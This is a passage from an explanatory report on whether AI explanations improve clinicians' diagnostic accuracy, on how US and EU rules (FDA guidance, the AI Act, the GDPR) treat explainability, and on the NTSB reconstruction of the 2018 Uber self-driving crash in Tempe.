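| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the sound model, clinicians who saw explanations gained 1.5 points more than those who did not, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is slightly too strong, because the interval includes an improvement of 7.2 points, which would have undone most of the harm. Still, this evidence is too weak for a hospital to rely on explanations as a safeguard.

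The biased model also did much more harm than the sound one did good. Taking the averages at face value, predictions without explanations would help overall only if fewer than about 20% of them were biased (2.9 / 14.2). With explanations, the limit would be about 33%. These figures are rough because each clinician saw only three vignettes of each kind, but they show why an AI that is usually right can still do harm.

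### The melanoma studies

Explanations had a better result in a dermatology study. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified skin images. The researchers had trained the classifier on features that dermatologists had annotated, so its explanations named a feature that dermatologists already use in diagnosis and marked where it appeared.

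The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The average gain is small in practice. One image in 16 is worth roughly 6 points, so the dermatologists got less than half an image more right on average.

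Some or all of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second time. Everyone diagnosed the images first with AI advice alone, then again with explanations added, and no group saw the advice alone twice for comparison. The study also combined two experiments. Among 51 dermatologists whose eye movements were tracked by webcam, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Among 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant, perhaps because the group was small.

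The same group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the later study had better results. Its classifier was more accurate, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence as they worked. They also saw only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident, whereas the earlier system showed all of them, including doubtful ones. Showing less of the classifier's output may have made the explanations more useful.

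The 20 dermatologists who did worse are weak evidence that explanations harm some people, because each judged only 16 images and many would have scored differently the second time anyway. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* also found that some clinicians did worse with explanations when they estimated the length of a pregnancy from images. Clinicians' confidence rose in that study, but their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. In the melanoma study, experience did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not simply reserve explanations for junior clinicians.

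### Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4

The largest gain in accuracy comes from an experiment with written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, which made 2,020 assessments. Each case had a few lines about the patient and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

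Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw a single diagnosis. The researchers infer that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

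A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, which were right more often.

| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists' accuracy where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every group | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |
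| Agreement with GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

One more correct diagnosis in 20 cases raises accuracy from 75% to 80%. That case alone could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, though probably fewer, because some radiologists would have diagnosed it correctly anyway.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every group or wrong in every group. On these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, and the group with the ranked list did slightly better. The radiologists without AI got 77.6% right.

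This test could easily have missed a real benefit from the reasoning, because the published percentages fit a set of only eight cases. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that it drops the cases where the kind of advice made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the group with step-by-step reasoning was still ahead. The 12.2 points are therefore good evidence that the advice and reasoning together helped radiologists in the experiment, but how much of the gain came from the reasoning is unclear.

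There is less support for the proposed mechanism, that reading GPT-4's reasoning helps radiologists catch its errors. Radiologists who read the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a plain answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time if its reasoning contained errors and 90.8% of the time if its reasoning was sound. This suggests they weren't checking the reasoning carefully, although each percentage is based on few cases.

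The ranked list had a clearer but harmful effect on reliance. Radiologists who saw it agreed with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They also report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so accepting its advice more often would raise accuracy even if the radiologists learned nothing from the explanations.

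In an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays, written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI, which was smaller when a saliency map accompanied the text.

### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) gave 125 participants from ten countries 50 head CT scans to search for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction alone, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Under-reliance reduced diagnostic performance more than over-reliance did. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

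*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and that its participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees. The advice was right for 80% of the scans. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For someone who is right 80% of the time unaided, this would mean a rise to about 88%. The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, so it does not show what the annotations added.

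Under-reliance did more harm in this trial, as one would expect when correct advice was four times as common as wrong advice. Rejecting a quarter of the 40 correct predictions would lose as many cases as accepting all ten wrong ones. A count of lost cases also doesn't show whether the AI's advice caused the error. A doctor who misses a bleed after ignoring correct advice might well have missed it without the AI, whereas wrong advice can lead a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis.

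Still, other evidence suggests that clinicians often rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both may be based on the same shadow in the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

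An annotation may help with under-reliance because the doctor can check it. If it marks a small bleed that the doctor overlooked, the doctor can look again and see the blood. The mark doesn't have to show what the network used to help in this way. A separate program that circled every real bleed would help just as much, while an accurate map of a shortcut the network relied on would not help the doctor find the bleed. Benefits to doctors in these experiments are therefore poor evidence that an explanation accurately describes how the network works.

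### Experts, lay people and timing

Physicians did best without any explanation in another recent study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). The 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people in the study saw a prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

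According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from the language model raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and were most accurate when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Expertise may not fully explain this difference, because the lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions.

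The results from Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, for clinicians, whether a model's recommendation is correct matters more than how it is presented. Replacing the sound model with the biased one lowered their accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, while explanations changed it by about 2 points at most. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that "how we present a recommendation matters as much as whether it's correct", which may be true for some lay people.

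The timing of explanations might matter as well. HospiMedica reports on a study in which people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. The study suggests asking users to commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output. This could reduce over-reliance, but it may also stop doctors from using good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early and hardly helped once doctors had formed a hypothesis. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm will depend on how often the system is wrong.

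### The overall evidence

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging systems. They classified the result of each study that explicitly measured an outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
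| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning protection against wrong advice. Two had negative results, including the Pavia study, in which clinicians accepted most of the wrong predictions.

The count of 23 positive results for decisions out of 34 overstates what explanations add, because some of the studies compared explained AI with no AI at all. In one study that the review lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% once they saw the AI's predictions, and 88.5% once they also saw saliency maps. The 0.8-point gain from the maps was not significant, and 31% of the changes that neurosurgeons made after seeing them were wrong.

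Most of the studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because of their size. The better studies tended to have less encouraging results for saliency maps and similar methods, which 37 of the 51 studies used. In one with 28 clinicians who assessed breast cancer cases, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. A larger experiment with 92 radiologists found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. The review left this experiment out of its count because people had designed the explanations by hand.

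AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a still smaller study, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI alone, and with AI plus heat maps, waiting at least a month between readings. They were often drawn to wrong AI signals. The study had only two readers at each of three levels of experience, too few to show much about who is most at risk of being misled.

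Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples or on medical concepts. When one system showed 16 readers similar past cases, their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust depend more on whether the system was correct. Such explanations may work because they make doctors compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area.

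The idea is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The largest study in favour of example-based explanations had 118 non-expert participants, and its main results were about trust, understanding and satisfaction. The review also stopped collecting studies before the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, in which physicians did better with a prediction alone than with similar images. The melanoma study of concept-based explanations is encouraging, but the gain was small and may partly come from clinicians looking a second time.

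### From vignettes to hospitals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Vignettes let researchers give everyone the same cases, with known diagnoses, and insert wrong advice without hurting anyone. But the experiments differ from ordinary work. Spitzer and colleagues used teaching cases with definite answers, left out the easiest and hardest ones, and set no upper time limit. A radiologist on a night shift has interruptions and a queue of scans, but can also look up earlier scans or phone the doctor who examined the patient.

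Disease is usually much more common in an experiment than on a ward, so a diagnostic system's warnings are more likely to be correct in the experiment. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If half the patients have the disease, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 patients have it, the system flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so fewer than one warning in six is correct. An explanation that persuades doctors to accept more warnings could improve their accuracy in the experiment but mainly lead them to accept false alarms on the ward.

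Only four of the studies Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in a clinical workflow with real or nearly real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. The two studies differed in specialty and explanation design, and there are too few like them to tell which difference mattered.

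Correct, annotated advice clearly helped in the trial by Gaube and colleagues, but AI does not always help in routine care. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head CT scans from routine care at one medical centre in 2021. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy in detecting brain bleeds or speed up their reports. The study doesn't contradict the trial, because it used a different system and did not test explanations, but it shows that a hospital cannot assume AI will bring the benefits seen in an experiment.

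More realistic simulations could narrow the gap. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians talk to a simulated patient and have to ask for the symptoms and examination findings that a vignette would include. The researchers count how often physicians submit a wrong diagnosis suggested by the AI. Studies of working systems often do not measure the effect of explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in small clinics. Only two gave clinicians any explanation, and none tested whether it affected their decisions.

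Doctors who use a system every day may also behave differently from people who see it for an hour. They might learn which kinds of scan it gets wrong, if they find out how their patients fared. They might stop looking at the explanations, or lose some of their skill. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to detect such changes, and none measured whether patients did better.

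## What do medical regulators require to be explained?

In the United States, whether the government regulates a medical program can depend on whether its recommendations can be explained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including much diagnostic software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from that category, provided that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. A program that reads scans is still a device, even if its results come with a good explanation.

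### Four criteria in US law

Decision-support software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies have good reason to follow it.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
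2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

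The distinction between signals and medical information can be subtle. A potassium level in a patient's record is medical information, but software that calculates the level from an instrument's raw signal is a device. A single glucose test result is information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A CT scan is an image, but the radiologist's written report on it is information.

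### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that companies seeking to meet the fourth criterion state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and what quality they must have. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether it suits her patients. The output should come with relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted values.

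None of this requires a company to explain a network's internal computation. The FDA lists AI among the acceptable methods, alongside expert panels and statistical models, and asks only for a summary "at a level of detail appropriate for the intended user". A company could say that it trained a network on the records of 60,000 patients from eight hospitals, name the inputs and report how often the network was wrong in each age group. A doctor would learn a lot about when to trust the network, but not why it gave her patient a high score.

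The FDA goes a little further than this. It advises companies to show how the software's logic applied to the patient. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because the doctor cannot tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

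A list of a neural network's key variables would normally come from a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which can give identical scores to networks that behave quite differently. The FDA suggests that some developers test whether users can understand the information, but it does not ask anyone to test whether the list accurately reflects how the network works, so it might well accept a clear list of the wrong variables.

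The criterion suits other kinds of software better than neural networks. In another of the FDA's examples, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and which studies best match the patient. An oncologist with enough time could read the studies and disagree with the ranking. A neural network can't provide such a list, because what it learned from its training cases is spread across its parameters.

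Software that warns of an emergency such as a stroke or sepsis cannot meet the criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the warning. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. In experiments, explanations also rarely helped clinicians notice wrong advice. The legal criterion is whether the software is intended to make independent review possible, which is much easier to establish than whether doctors carry out that review or catch errors.

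### A heart-risk tool

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The third criterion covers software that offers options, so a program that gives one specific output does not strictly meet it. The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated such risk scores as a reason to regulate. That guidance drew criticism, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It therefore leaves the heart program unregulated under a policy that it could reverse without a change in the law.

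Small changes to the tool would make it subject to the device rules again. The last row of the table shows how the FDA's treatment of written reports applies to this example.

| Version of the tool | FDA's approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP | Does not enforce device rules | Doctors can review the basis |
| Same data, risk over the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device | Too urgent for a proper review |
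| Same data plus genetic variants | Regulates as a device | The variants have no established relevance |
| Same data plus a CT scan of the heart | Regulates as a device | The tool analyses an image |
| Same data plus a radiologist's report on the scan | Need not enforce device rules | The report is medical information |

The type of data and the urgency of the decision matter more here than how opaque the tool is. A network that combines four measurements in a complicated way can also be opaque, and adding a saliency map to the CT version would not free it from regulation. Treating images differently still makes some sense, because a doctor can notice a wrong value among four measurements but not a faint property of the scanner that the network has learned to use in a scan.

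### What the FDA expects of image software

When software is classed as a medical device, the company has to follow the device rules, but the classification alone does not require the software to provide explanations. For most diagnostic software, the rules include an FDA review before sale. The company usually shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is called 510(k) clearance. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval.

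The evidence regulators require depends on the type of device. The US device regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, have a separate class for software that helps radiologists diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer. A company making this software must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It must also test the software on its own and show that radiologists perform better with it. The labelling must name the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also summarize the test results, broken down by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment.

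These rules require a company to show that its software improves a person's decisions, without requiring that anyone can explain its output. Separate figures for each type of equipment could expose a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, if the company's test includes enough different hospitals and machines.

A heart-scan tool of this general kind is already on the market. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, the FDA cleared Caption Health's ultrasound software in January 2022. The software estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A cardiologist can check the estimate by hand from the same images. A score for a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years would be much harder to check, because nothing in the images shows whether the patient will have one.

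The FDA encourages companies to explain how their software works when they can. In 2024, it and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. The principles define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The regulators evidently expected the logic of some devices to be unavailable.

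### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" systems. Medical software usually becomes high-risk through Annex I, which lists existing product laws, including the EU's medical device rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI system qualifies if it is either a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software that uses AI. A machine-learning version of the heart-risk tool would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe with or without the scan. Some simple devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, are not high-risk under this rule.

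Article 13 requires the company to make a system transparent enough for the organization using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

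Neither article applies to medical devices yet. In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Even then, many systems already in hospitals will be exempt. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a company may keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

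Besides a delay, medical device trade associations wanted the AI requirements to apply only through device law, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this, according to Taylor Wessing. The final text made that change for machinery but not for medical devices, so device manufacturers will have to satisfy both sets of rules.

The amendment offers them some relief. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements because product law already provides equal or better protection. Articles 13 and 14 are among the requirements it may limit. Device law already requires detailed instructions for users, so it overlaps considerably with Article 13, but it covers automation bias less thoroughly. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI.

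### Must every medical AI explain its reasoning?

People often say that the AI Act requires medical AI to explain its reasoning. The Act's introduction gives this some support, since it describes transparency in terms of "appropriate traceability and explainability". A regulator could argue that a hospital cannot interpret a pneumonia score of 0.8 without knowing what in the X-ray produced it.

Article 13 is more easily read as a weaker requirement. If the hospital knows from the instructions that 80% of patients with a given score had pneumonia, and that the figure is lower for X-rays from portable machines, a doctor can interpret the score and use it sensibly. The words "where applicable" also suggest that legislators expected some high-risk systems to be unable to explain their outputs. The technical standards may settle how much transparency is enough, but the text does not require every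 system to give reasons, let alone faithful ones.

Article 86 does give a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organization bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

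But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, a different list from the one that makes most medical devices high-risk. Annex III is organized by use, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and has no general entry for diagnosis. A few of its entries do concern health:

- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and services, including healthcare
- systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance
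- systems that prioritize emergency calls or triage emergency patients

The elderly woman with a pneumonia score of 0.8 would therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her diagnosis. She might have a right to an explanation if an AI triage system had put her at the back of the emergency department queue. Some triage systems are probably both medical devices and on the Annex III list. The 2026 amendment sends these systems through the assessment procedure in device law but leaves them on the list.

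Even for triage, the hospital has to explain its decision and the part the AI played in it. It might tell the patient that the system rated her case as less urgent because of her pulse, temperature and stated symptoms, and that a nurse agreed. It is unclear whether the "main elements" it must explain also include how the network weighed those findings. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the information must let people challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the pulse and temperature would be more useful to her than an account of the network's layers, because she could point out if the nurse had recorded either reading wrongly.

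The date when the right begins is also in some doubt. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk and so nobody can use the right yet.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

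Patients in Europe may also have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice concluded in an earlier case that people should learn both the method behind a result and the reasons for it.

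The Court addressed the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

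The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in Articles 13, 14 or 86 of the AI Act. A plausible explanation based on the customer's credit history would presumably not comply if the score had depended on something else. The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

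Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital program decides by itself whom to refer to a cardiologist, and refers everyone with a heart risk above 10%. It gives a man with a blood BNP of 60 a risk of 8%. The hospital runs the program again with higher values and finds that a BNP of 90 would have led to a referral. This is true even if nobody understands the program's parameters, and the man can use it to ask whether the laboratory mixed up his sample. A decision based on a scan would be harder to explain this way, because the hospital would need an altered scan that changed the result, and the patient would have to make sense of the difference between the two scans.

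In medicine, the ruling applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, as defined in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a radiologist examines an X-ray, considers the network's score and then makes a diagnosis, the decision is not solely automated. A program that sends patients home or clears their X-rays without human review would probably meet the definition.

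A doctor's signature may not always keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it. The same might apply when a clinic buys scores from an outside company and almost always follows them, although it is uncertain how far a ruling about credit extends to medicine. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on health data, which generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital that fully automated a diagnosis would therefore have to do more than explain it.

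### Telling patients that AI was involved

Most patients therefore have no right to know why a diagnostic network gave its output, and many may not even learn that a hospital used one. The AI Act requires organizations to inform people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, and companies must make it clear when people are talking to a chatbot. A network that reads a patient's X-ray in the background usually falls under neither rule. Some places have gone further, including Texas, where a law that took effect in September 2025 requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

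A doctor can comply with such a law without understanding the network. She can say what the program did, whether she reached her own opinion before seeing its output, and how often it is wrong for similar patients. Ploug and Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that patients need this kind of information to contest a diagnosis: what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between it and the doctors. A hospital could supply all of this for a completely opaque network if someone had tested it properly.

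In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects a general duty to disclose such use. He warns that disclosure could harm patients by giving doctors and companies a way to avoid responsibility. A hospital might point to a signed form and say that the patient had accepted the risk. That is a real danger if disclosure is just one more sentence in a long consent form. Patients also do not expect to hear about every piece of software in a laboratory analyser.

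These arguments work better against routine notices than against telling a patient when AI has affected her care. Although the doctor in Vedaldi's mammogram example cannot tell the woman what the network detected, he can tell her that the warning came from the network alone, that he sees no sign of a tumour himself, and how often such warnings have been right. If she had to decide about a mastectomy without knowing this, she would probably assume that a radiologist had found something.

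## What must investigators find out after a crash?

A doctor who doubts a network's warning can often order another test before acting on it. After a crash, the car has already acted, usually within a second or two, and investigators have to reconstruct its behaviour from the data it recorded. They have seven main questions to answer:

1. Who or what was driving? It may have been the software, a person in the driver's seat, or both in turn, perhaps with advice from a remote worker.
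2. What did the sensors record? If the pedestrian is missing from the camera, radar and lidar data, better software would not have helped. (Lidar measures distances with laser light.)
3. What did the system classify each object as?
4. Where did it predict that each object would go?
5. What action did it choose, and when?
6. What would have prevented the crash or made it less severe?
7. Would other vehicles with the same software do the same thing?

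Vehicle rules determine how much of this data a company has to record and report.

Few people need to know everything about a crash. An injured person or a bereaved family wants to know what happened and who was responsible. An insurer has to divide the cost among the parties, so it may need to know which impact caused which injury. Engineers need to find the part of the software to change and check that the change works. Safety investigators look for anything that could prevent another crash, including better training or closer government supervision.

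The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault. US law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a family can have a detailed official account of a death and still need to get its own evidence from the company.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Volvo SUV operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

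Uber's software had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down from six seconds until about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the route. But the tablet's log recorded no input from her after she switched the software back on, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

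The radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was roughly 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The sensors were working, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the SUV's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
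| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
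| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The SUV was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the SUV was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The changes of classification did so much harm because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lidar places a woman 5.6 metres from the SUV's lane and, a second later, 4.2 metres from it. She is walking at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in three more seconds. If the software reclassifies her at that moment, it keeps only the second position and can't calculate her speed from that alone.

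Without a history of an object's movement, the software relied on assumptions about the object's class. It treated an "other" object as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. Neither assumption fitted a person walking across the road. The plan to steer around her to the right depended on her standing still, but she was walking from left to right, so it was useless 0.3 seconds later.

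The software then detected an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so it had programmed a one-second pause for the system to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

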